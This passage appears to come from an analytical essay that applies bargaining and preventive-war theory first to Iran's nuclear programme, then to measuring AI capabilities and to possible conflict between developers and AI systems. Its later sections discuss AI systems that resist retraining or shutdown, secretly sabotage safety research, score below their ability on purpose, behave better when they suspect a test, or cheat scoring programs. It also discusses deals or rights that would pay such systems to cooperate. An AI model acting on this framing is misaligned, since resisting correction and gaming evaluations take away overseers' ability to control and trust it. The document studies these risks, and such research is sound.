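By then the United States and Israel had attacked again. The strikes began on 28 February 2026, killed Khamenei and other senior officials, and started a wider war. If the worry was enrichment, Gabbard's written testimony implies that they attacked a rival that had not resumed its programme. The hidden-arming model allows for such an attack when D does not trust a clean report. But enrichment was not the only worry. Associated Press lists the targets as command facilities, air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and airfields. ABC News (2026) reported that at the same hearing the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called Iran an "immediate threat" and pointed to its build-up of missiles during negotiations. The second campaign is therefore much weaker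 evidence about nuclear uncertainty than the first.

The attacks have left outsiders knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. It has also been unable to verify the stockpile of highly enriched uranium, which it should check every month under its guidelines. Grossi estimates that a tenth of that stockpile would be enough for a bomb, so inspectors would have to account for more than nine tenths of it to rule out a weapon.

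An attack can thus set a programme back and still leave the attacker more suspicious. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that R is secretly building a bomb, and that inspectors would detect a secret programme nine times in ten. After a clean report, the chance falls to 1.1 per cent. Suppose an attack halves the initial chance to 5 per cent, but without inspectors D would detect only one secret programme in five. If D then finds nothing, the chance is 4 per cent, nearly four times the chance after the inspectors' clean report. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches a second-hand report from June 2026. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* states that Western officials saw a greater risk of a covert Iranian weapon than before the first strikes.

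Iran has told the IAEA that it cannot discuss renewed monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and insisted that inspectors keep what they learn confidential. These objections reflect the fear of exposure that makes inspections hard to agree on, although in this case Iran's enemies have already bombed the sites in question. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran may be both stonewalling and afraid of exposure. A government hiding uranium would refuse inspections, and so might one hiding only the location of its remaining facilities.

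The United States and Iran tried to reach a settlement in June 2026. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that their memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Washington could therefore restore the sanctions if Iran cheated. But nobody can confirm that Iran has diluted all its uranium without knowing how much it still has. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by early December the talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States said it was enforcing a naval blockade. The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that the Americans had repeatedly started wars or broken agreements during negotiations. Whether or not it is justified, his complaint concerns whether D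 will leave R alone if R complies, which the models often assume it will.

### Experiments on shifting power

Historical cases seldom differ in only one respect, but an experimenter can change the size of a power shift and hold everything else constant. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley has members of the public read short descriptions of a dispute between the United States and another country. The descriptions vary in whether the United States is declining or rising, how large the shift is, and whether the two countries have publicly committed themselves to the existing division of territory. Respondents choose what the United States should do and explain why in their own words, and Tingley uses software to sort the explanations into topics.

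When the United States is declining, a larger shift in power makes respondents more worried that the other side will not keep its word and more willing to use force, as the theory of visible shifts predicts. Their explanations vary more than the theory implies. Some respondents reason about what the other country will do once it is stronger, others only compare costs and benefits, and others look for an alternative to force. People can therefore support a preventive attack without following the model's reasoning.

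Respondents who read about a rising United States fit the theory less well, because only a minority want to use the new power to get better terms. If governments were equally restrained, D would have less to fear from R's growth. In the running example of hidden arming, if only 40 per cent of armed rivals went on to demand more, D would have to put the chance that R has armed at 83 per cent, rather than one third, before it attacked. If fewer than a third of them demanded more, D would never attack. But the public may be more restrained than the leaders who would negotiate, and American respondents may judge their own country more kindly than a rival would.

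Tingley also finds that earlier public commitments weaken the effect of a large shift in power, even though breaking them carries no built-in penalty. In the models, such promises have no effect. Tingley attributes the result partly to a wish for consistency, since many people dislike breaking a commitment and may expect others to feel the same way. Promises of restraint may therefore help, although an aggressive rival could exploit them.

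Laboratory games pay subjects according to the outcome, so they come closer to the models than surveys, in which respondents lose nothing by choosing war. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had subjects repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. They wasted more of the resource when another round was more likely. This agrees with Fearon's result that patience makes smaller shifts in power dangerous, but it is the opposite of the usual finding that people cooperate better when they expect to meet again.

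Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) uses laboratory experiments to separate the two standard explanations of war, commitment problems and private information. A commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. This fits the view that commitment problems are the stronger cause, and is in tension with Monteiro's conclusion that theorists have overrated them. But private information could add little if the coming shift had already pushed most pairs of subjects towards conflict. Subjects also knew that power was going to shift, so the result does not show what they would do if they were unsure whether it would.

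These experiments mostly test how people respond to a shift in power they can see. To test hidden arming, an experimenter would have one subject decide in secret whether to pay for future strength and another decide whether to attack, and would vary how often the second subject learns of the first one's choice. With the costs of the running example, about 80 independent pairs in each group would usually be enough to distinguish the attack rate predicted without detection, 83 per cent, from the 64 per cent predicted when detection works four times in five. Measuring how often subjects arm would be more revealing, because the model predicts more arming as detection improves, up to the threshold, whereas people who simply fear being caught would arm less often with each improvement.

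## How well developers can measure what a new AI model can do

The developer of a new AI model often does not know what the model can do, whereas in most of the bargaining models R knows what its own arms can do. Nobody specifies an AI model's abilities before training, so the developer has to discover them afterwards by testing. The developer is much like R in Gibilisco and colleagues' game, who must pay to learn its own strength, except that AI tests leave some doubt however much the developer spends.

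A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that a developer or an outside tester gives a model to find out what it can do. The tasks are a small sample of everything people might use the model for, so the score is an estimate, subject to random error and bias. Random error comes from luck in which tasks the testers picked and how the model's attempts turned out. It can raise or lower the score, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Bias shifts the score in the same direction every time, and adding more tasks of the same kind does not remove it.

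### Too few hard tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

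METR fits a curve to each model's results, as METR (2026) explained in an analysis published in March. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the chance of success is

1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, which is roughly where METR's estimates put Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the AI developer Anthropic released in February 2026. It should then pass 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 72 minutes, half of those that take 12 hours, and 40 per cent of those that take 24.

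Because a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a little luck can change the estimate of its horizon a lot. Suppose testers had only the results from 20 tasks of 12 hours each. A model with a true horizon of 12 hours should pass ten. If it passed 12, they would estimate its horizon at 24 hours, and if it passed eight, at 6 hours. About one time in four, it would pass fewer than eight or more than 12. Repeating the same tasks is of limited help, so testers need new ones to learn much more. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model from the developer OpenAI, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

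METR's suite had only about 230 tasks in March, none longer than 30 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The range for Opus 4.6 was wider still, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The suite had few very long tasks, and Opus 4.6 could do most of them at least some of the time, so there were few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. That interval covers about two years of progress at the pace Cotra gives for 2019–2025, when time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year.

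Even so, the measurement of 12 hours convinced Cotra, who now works at METR, that her January forecast was much too low, although she did not take the figure literally. She had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026.

In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also becoming more difficult to measure. METR had added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

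Some other tests are no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reported 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and 100 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench. OpenAI described the last two scores as the most those tests could measure. Full marks put only a lower bound on a model's ability, so these tests understate what the strongest models can do, and two models with full marks may still differ greatly.

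### Bias in the yardstick

METR also recalculated the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although that would have been a strictly better performance, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50 per cent at a longer task length. The failures also lowered the 80 per cent horizon, which almost doubled in the recalculation.

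Estimates of how long each task takes a human are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task, a researcher guesses its length, and 80 per cent of those guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. The people METR hires are new to the material and take longer than an employee who knows it, which also makes the models look better.

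METR's March analysis gives the effect of several changes on the results for recent models.

| Change to the analysis | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fit other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Correct for errors in human times | perhaps 30% lower (range 0–60%) | perhaps 20% higher (range 0–50%) |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower | little change |
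| Drop tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, similar for most others | lower for most |

The difference in the last row may be random error rather than bias. A model trained on the public tasks would do unusually well on them, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks at which Opus 4.6 excelled, and METR suspects that the difference mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

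Most of these changes lower the headline figure, but some corrections raise it. METR bases its human times only on people who finished the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount does not affect their growth rate. Developers can therefore trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

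The steady doubling of AI time horizons need not mean that ability is growing in equal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

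### Tools and effort

A model's score also depends on the tools it has and how long it may work. METR connects each model to software that lets it run programs and act over many steps, then tries different set-ups on a small group of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, up to a limit on time and tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the tools suit the model badly or the limit is too tight, the score is too low. Users may find better tools months after release, so a developer's first measurement tends to understate what people will eventually do with the model.

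A model may cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records many cases of this in tests of GPT-5. METR looks for such runs with software and by hand, but any that it misses raise the model's score.

Effort can make a very large difference. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50 per cent time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The tasks used were different from METR's and nearly saturated, so dividing one of METR's horizons by this one would not give the value of written reasoning. Forecasts from data up to April 2026 had predicted that horizons of this kind would reach about 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

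Unequal conditions can also distort a comparison between models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next, while OpenAI's chart showed older models tested under less favourable conditions, as the software company MindStudio points out. If customers will use Astra that way, the score may be a fair estimate of what it can do for them. But the comparison still exaggerates how much better Astra is than the older models.

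Models may also differ in how much they gain from extra effort. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested this in December 2026 to explain why perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had departed from its earlier trend in OpenAI's data while two indices of capability had not. If METR's hypothesis is right, a test with a small token limit and a test with a large one could rank the same models differently and both be correct.

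### Test scores and real work

Tests favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, but much real work has no such answers. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tried six models on tasks taken from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of test results.

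The models did better on some tasks than others, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a developer that saves money by letting a model grade such tasks would further inflate its estimate of what the model can do.

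METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar".

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80 per cent horizons implied by index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on the use of AI inside their companies. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference probably comes from differences between the people whose working times are compared, since an employee who knows a project can finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day. Converting index scores to task lengths also introduces errors. The ratios are therefore better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its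 size.

The bias also varies with the kind of work. Test scores overstate what models can do where success depends on judgement, but they can understate it where a model can check its own progress and keep trying. By early 2026, for example, AI agents had written programs such as a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. A time horizon of 12 hours would have been a poor guide to this work, which the agents could do because the specification was precise and the result was easy to check.

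### One success or sixteen

A high score can also hide erratic performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The test had 136 groups of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times.

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, its ordinary score is 83 per cent. Its best-case score over four attempts is 100 per cent, because any four of the six answers include at least one correct one. Its consistency score over four attempts is 33 per cent, because only a third of the possible sets of four contain only correct answers.

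The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. They got at least one answer right in every group of 16 answers, and all 16 right in 85.8 per cent of groups on average. If each answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being correct, that second figure would be 61 per cent, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Most of them involved reading images, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

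These figures exaggerate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human testers answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try score on the full set.

The ordinary single-try score can overstate or understate a model's ability, depending on the use the developer has in mind. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete ten steps without an error only 74 per cent of the time, so its score overstates how well it would run a factory or a military supply line. The score understates how useful a model would be to an attacker who needs to break into a computer only once, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of five will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89 per cent of the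 time.

### Models that suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in a UK government test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, rather than what it can do. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, and running more tests that it recognises will not correct the error.

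The effect on capability scores is harder to predict, because a model that suspects it is being tested might put in more effort or less. It might even deliberately score below its ability, although METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking than earlier models that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Outsiders had to judge the claim mostly from what Anthropic and its partners published.

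Epoch AI reviewed that public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It confirmed a real jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so an outsider relying on the trend would have expected such a model around November. It remained unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

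Skill at exploiting software flaws is easier to measure than skill at finding new ones. An attack on a test system either works or fails, a computer can tell which, and testers can give different models the same flaws. A count of newly found flaws is much harder to interpret. Suppose a model reports 500 flaws in a widely used program. If 400 are real and existing tools would have found 300 of those, the gain is 100 flaws, and it is smaller still if few of them would help an attacker. To measure the gain, testers have to check each report and run the older tools with equal effort. A developer that publishes only the raw count will overstate it.

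General tests could not establish what the new models could do. In May, METR added a result for an early version of Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, in the same update as its warning about measurements above 16 hours. By September, Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer measure how far one leading model is ahead of another at hacking.

Anthropic could keep testing Mythos Preview after April, but a rival government without access had to rely on the announcement, the decision to restrict the model, and whatever results Anthropic and its partners chose to publish. The government's estimate of the model's strength therefore included Anthropic's errors as well as its own.

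## What the models imply for developers and for states facing AI

If a future AI system has aims of its own, its developer may have to judge both what the system can do and how well it could resist control. Several researchers have applied the theory of war to that possibility.

### Goldstein's argument

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could replace people across a wide range of jobs. Goldstein assumes that these systems have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, while much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain because they could win while losing almost nothing.

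The first premise is that AI strength is unusually hard to judge. Test scores do not show how likely an AI is to win a conflict, and there are no earlier conflicts of this kind to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on machines. Developers cannot read a system's plans from its inner workings, and systems behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings.

This difficulty causes war only if the two sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein recognises that they might find the outcome equally hard to judge and still agree, but gives three reasons to expect disagreement. People and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may assume that AI will always be docile. Each side also has a motive to bluff, and bluffs work better when strength is hard to measure.

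The disagreement must also be large to prevent a settlement. In this version of the bargaining model, war destroys a fixed share of everything in dispute. If that share is 20 per cent, no bargain can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.25. People who put their chance at 0.7 could settle with a system that put its own at 0.5, but people who were certain of winning could not settle with a system that put its chance above 0.25.

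The second cause of war is a shift in power. AI systems improve as developers train them with more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may eventually speed up the research that improves them. People might attack an AI system before it grows stronger because they could not rely on it to keep a bargain afterward. Some compromises would themselves shift power, such as an off switch that weakens the AI system or a right to improve itself that strengthens it.

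To address the first cause, Goldstein recommends better capability tests, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. The remedy for the second is to limit how fast capabilities grow, partly by restricting the use of AI to improve AI. A third cause, the lack of shared limits such as borders and protected civilians, affects how far a war would escalate more than whether it would start.

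### What joining the two causes adds

Goldstein treats shifts in power and disagreement about strength as separate causes of conflict. In practice people would face both problems at once, and each can make the other worse.

In the two-period example, a side with a 0.9 chance of victory today attacks if it expects its chance to fall below about 0.63. A side with a 0.8 chance attacks only if it expects a fall below about 0.42. Suppose people have a 0.8 chance today and correctly expect it to fall to 0.6. They keep the peace if they know their present chance, but attack if they think it is 0.9, even though war is worth 0.16 less to them than peace. Overestimating its present chance of victory can therefore lead a side to start a preventive war even when its forecast is right.

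A wrong forecast can also cause a war when both sides agree about today's odds. People might expect a sudden jump in capability that never comes and attack an AI system that would have stayed weak. Goldstein's first cause, disagreement about who would win, cannot explain this war.

The combination also complicates the remedies. Better measurement of present strength reduces disagreement, but early news of a coming jump can give people a reason to attack. In an earlier example, where the chance of a rise was 30 per cent, D never attacked without such news, but with it D attacked every rival that was about to rise. A limit on growth avoids this problem, but how strict it must be depends on how strong people think they are now. If they put their chance of victory today at 0.9, they have no preventive motive as long as they expect that chance to stay above 0.63. If poor tests made them certain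 of victory today, they would have to expect their chance to stay above about 0.84. Someone would also have to verify the limit, since secret growth beyond it would be a form of hidden arming.

### A developer facing a new system

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) defines a human attack on an AI system broadly, to include shutting the system down, retraining it, or controlling it so completely that it cannot pursue its own goals. Under that definition, the terms of the bargaining models have rough equivalents in conflict between humans and AI systems.

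| Bargaining models | A developer and a new AI system |
|---|---|
| Declining side (D) | The developer, which may lose control |
| Rising side (R) | The system, or the stronger systems that succeed it |
| Preventive attack | Retraining, restricting or withdrawing the system |
| Effect of arming (E) | What the system could later gain by resisting |
| Cost of attack (C) | Lost work, plus any damage if the system resists |
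| Concession | Money, computing power or freedom in return for cooperation |

Withholding a system from the public does not always fit this table. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it. The rising side in that case was would-be hackers, and Anthropic did not have to assume that the system had aims of its own.

When the possible rival is the AI system itself, a developer can use the two-offer rule to decide when to concede. Suppose the stake is control over the system's work and the resources it uses. A strong system could get 0.30 of the stake by resisting, a weak one could get 0.02, and resistance by a strong system would destroy a further 0.42. If the developer offers generous terms, it gives up 0.30 whether the system is strong or weak. If it offers minimal terms, it gives up only 0.02 to a weak system, but a strong system resists and the developer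 loses 0.72. Generous terms are better if the developer thinks the probability that the system is strong is above 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.42), or 40 per cent. If resistance would destroy only 0.07, the threshold is 80 per cent.

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the system is strong, and the larger loss is at stake. Without a test, it offers minimal terms and meets resistance 30 per cent of the time. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time raises its estimate to 63 per cent after a strong result and lowers it to 10 per cent after a weak one. The developer now makes generous offers after strong results. It meets resistance only 6 per cent of the time, but gives a weak system more than necessary 14 per cent of the time.

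### When preventive action is cheap

The developer also has a third option, which is to retrain the system. War between states is nearly always expensive, whereas software companies routinely replace faulty products.

Suppose retraining always removes the danger, at a loss of 0.05 to the developer. Retraining is then always better than offering generous terms, and better than offering minimal terms whenever the developer thinks the chance that the system is strong is above 4 per cent. If the developer retrains systems at that threshold, about 96 in every 100 of them will have been weak. Retraining is still the right choice, because the loss from each unnecessary retraining is so small.

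However, a strong system might resist retraining. If it succeeds half the time and the losses are the same as before, the best choice depends on how suspicious the developer is.

| Chance that the system is strong | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Minimal terms |
| 9% to 69% | Retraining |
| Above 69% | Generous terms |

Better tests can replace preventive action with bargaining. Suppose the developer starts with the same 30 per cent suspicion that the system is strong. A test that is right eight times in ten leaves it 10 per cent sure after a weak result and 63 per cent sure after a strong one, and it retrains in both cases. With a test that is right nine times in ten, those figures become 5 and 79 per cent. Instead of retraining, the developer then offers minimal terms after a weak result and generous terms after a strong one. This supports Goldstein's call for better measurement,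 provided that strong systems do not deliberately score low.

The developer may also ignore losses that fall on other people. Salib and Goldstein note that a company keeps the benefits of shutting a system down, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on people outside the company. Suppose the developer bears only 0.10 of the 0.42 that resistance would destroy. It then retrains at any suspicion above 17 per cent and never makes a generous offer, even when certain that the system is strong. If everyone's losses were counted, generous terms would be better at any suspicion above 69 per cent.

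### Where the comparison with a rival state fails

In the hidden-arming model, D's threat to attack can keep R from arming. A developer has little use for such a threat, because it decides for itself whether to train a stronger system. It could avoid the shift in power by not training one, although a competitor might then do so instead. Part of the commitment problem is therefore between developers, who cannot count on one another to hold back.

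Deterrence would matter more if AI systems could add to their own power in secret. Salib and Goldstein consider systems that own property and could spend it on data, computing power or weapons. They would grant property rights only on the condition that systems do not use their wealth to become more dangerous. They also oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems, because secrecy would make the systems' capabilities harder to estimate and conflict more likely.

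Another difference is that the system may not know its own strength, because its developer may have test results that the system has never seen. In the two-offer example, a system that knew only that it had a 30 per cent chance of being strong would expect to get 0.104 by resisting. It would accept an offer of that size, with no risk of conflict. If the system then learned its test scores, the developer would again face either a strong system that would accept no less than 0.30 or a weak one that would accept 0.02.

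Some systems may be unable to keep a bargain. A system's apparent goals can change with the wording of a request, so an agreement in one conversation may have no effect in the next. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that a deal is possible as long as the system behaves better when people offer one and responds to whether they keep their word. By that standard, even an inconsistent system could trade evidence for an immediate payment, but keeping a promise to behave well for months would take far more consistency.

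The system may also have no aims that conflict with the developer's, in which case it would not resist however strong it was. Suppose half of new systems are strong, but only one in ten of those has aims that would lead it to resist. The chance that a new system is both strong and would resist is then 5 per cent, not 50. If retraining works half the time, the developer would offer minimal terms at 5 per cent and retrain at 50. Capability tests don't measure aims, so the one-in-ten figure has to come from alignment evaluations, which systems may recognise as tests.

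### Legal rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein argue that people and AI systems may fight even if neither misjudges the other. In their basic game, each side either attacks or ignores the other. Each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

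The payoffs reflect current law, under which an AI system is property. A company would rather run a system that shares 80 per cent of its goals than one that shares 40 per cent, so it has reason to replace the less aligned system. A system that expects to be replaced has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down would not solve this problem, because people could later withdraw it.

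They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Each trade would benefit both parties, and war would end the trade. If trade raises each side's payoff under peace to 8,000, a side that expects peace now does best by keeping it, although a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. Each side holds back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that the other will hold back. If trade raised the payoff only to 5,500, that chance would have to be at least two in three.

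Hidden strength matters in this second game. A system that could gain 9,000 by attacking alone would attack despite the trade, and people might be unable to tell it from one that would gain 5,000. Salib and Goldstein think that only an extraordinarily powerful system would prefer attacking to trading, one that could win while losing almost nothing and had no use for human labour. A system better than people at every task might still gain by leaving the less valuable tasks to them.

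But property also makes AI systems more powerful, so the concession that gives a system a reason to keep the peace might later help it become strong enough to do without trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger but judge that, where rights make any difference, they are much more likely to reduce the risk of conflict than to increase it. That judgement depends on how quickly the gains from trade grow compared with the system's power, which their game cannot determine because its payoffs are fixed.

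### Paying early systems to cooperate

Developers could offer deals without waiting for a change in the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes paying early schemers, which it defines as AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have more than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

An early schemer is in some ways a declining side itself, because its developer will soon replace it with a stronger system that may have different goals. People and the early system would then both lose from a takeover by its successor, so they may gain by working together.

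In the proposed deal, the developer donates money to a foundation that represents the system's interests. In return, the system demonstrates that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its developer's. It also stops sabotaging safety research and reports security flaws it knows about. Most of the money stays in trust until people have better tools for checking whether the system kept its word.

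Suppose that without a deal the early system has a 1 per cent chance of gaining control and its successor has a 30 per cent chance, which leaves people with a 69 per cent chance. With the early system's help, the successor's chance falls to 20 per cent. People can then give the early system up to 11 of the remaining 80 points and be no worse off than without a deal. The early system needs to expect at least 1 point, so a deal is possible if it believes there is at least about a 9 per cent chance that people will hand over the 11 points.

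Now suppose the early system has a 12 per cent chance of gaining control by itself, which leaves people with 58 per cent. People can promise the system up to 22 points without making themselves worse off. The system must expect at least 12 points from the deal, so it must be at least 55 per cent sure of receiving the full 22. Deals are therefore easiest with weak systems, as Redwood Research argues, because they can accept a doubtful promise.

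When people cannot tell how strong an AI system is, they again have to choose between two offers. Suppose either system would be 60 per cent sure of receiving what it was offered. The weaker system would accept about 1.7 points, and the stronger one would want 20. People do better with the smaller offer unless they are at least 90 per cent sure that they face the stronger system. They lose little if the stronger system refuses, because meeting its demand would use up most of what they would gain from its help.

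Redwood Research sees the difficulty of making credible promises as the main obstacle to deals with AI systems. AI systems cannot go to court, and their developers often give them false information in tests. Entering talks is also risky for a system, because by default it will forget them while the developer keeps a record of anything it reveals. Governments similarly fear that inspectors will expose their weaknesses. *A taxonomy of barriers* suggests telling every system to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that taking part would reveal nothing unless the system accepted a deal.

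*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats promises as less of an obstacle, but gives more weight to the risk that there will be too little to gain from a deal. If capabilities jump quickly, a system may go from being too weak to need paying to being too strong to accept a deal. Developers may also be unable to check whether the system has done what it agreed to do. A demonstration of misbehaviour is easy to verify, but it may take years to learn whether a system did its best at safety research. The paper therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, with payments that people cannot take back.

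Payments meant for dangerous actors can also attract harmless ones. In Benson and Wen's model with inspections, even a harmless state armed so that it could collect money for disarming. A well-behaved AI system might similarly claim to be misaligned if its developer rewarded confessions. As a partial answer, a comment under *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. A demonstration of covert sabotage would be harder to fake than a confession, though a capable system might stage one.

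A company may also lack the authority to promise what an AI system wants. A reader of the taxonomy objected that technology firms cannot negotiate for their government or for humanity, and that a government that took the risk seriously would strongly disapprove of private talks with systems known to be misaligned. The taxonomy's author mostly agreed, and would welcome governments as the human party to such deals.

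### States watching a rival's AI

In a rivalry between states, R is the side with the new AI system and D is the side that fears it. R's progress is hidden from D. Satellites can show a data centre's size, and analysts can estimate its computing capacity, but neither reveals which algorithms run there or how capable the resulting systems are, especially if a company keeps its best systems for internal use.

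Intelligence also goes out of date quickly. If time horizons grew at their 2019–2025 pace, a year-old report would understate a rival's current horizon by a factor of nearly four. A spy inside the leading laboratory might keep D up to date, but D could not be sure that the spy had seen everything.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think this threat could discourage such attempts.

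The hidden-arming model supports this idea only under fairly strict conditions. D must be able to detect a bid for dominance, and R must be willing to give up the bid if threatened. Data centres have great civilian value, so R may want them whatever D threatens. A threat against a particular training run would be more precise, but a run is harder to see than a data centre. D might then attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake or notice a dangerous one too late.

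Lowering the cost of sabotage makes D's threat to act more credible, but it also lowers the level of suspicion at which D acts. In the running example of hidden arming, where an attack costs 0.10, D acts once it is more than one-third sure. If a cyberattack that cost 0.01 were as effective, D would act at just over 3 per cent. At that level of suspicion, about 97 of every 100 acts of sabotage would hit a project that did not pose the suspected danger. If the victims retaliated, the true cost would be much higher than 0.01.

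### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Publishing test results might reduce mistaken attacks, but it can also create a danger of accidents. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful technology, where each can improve its chance of winning by spending less on safety. The results concern accidents that harm both states, so they do not show whether openness makes a preventive attack more likely.

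Each state's performance is its research capability minus what it devotes to safety. If one state leads the other in performance by *L*, its chance of winning the race is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*mL*)),

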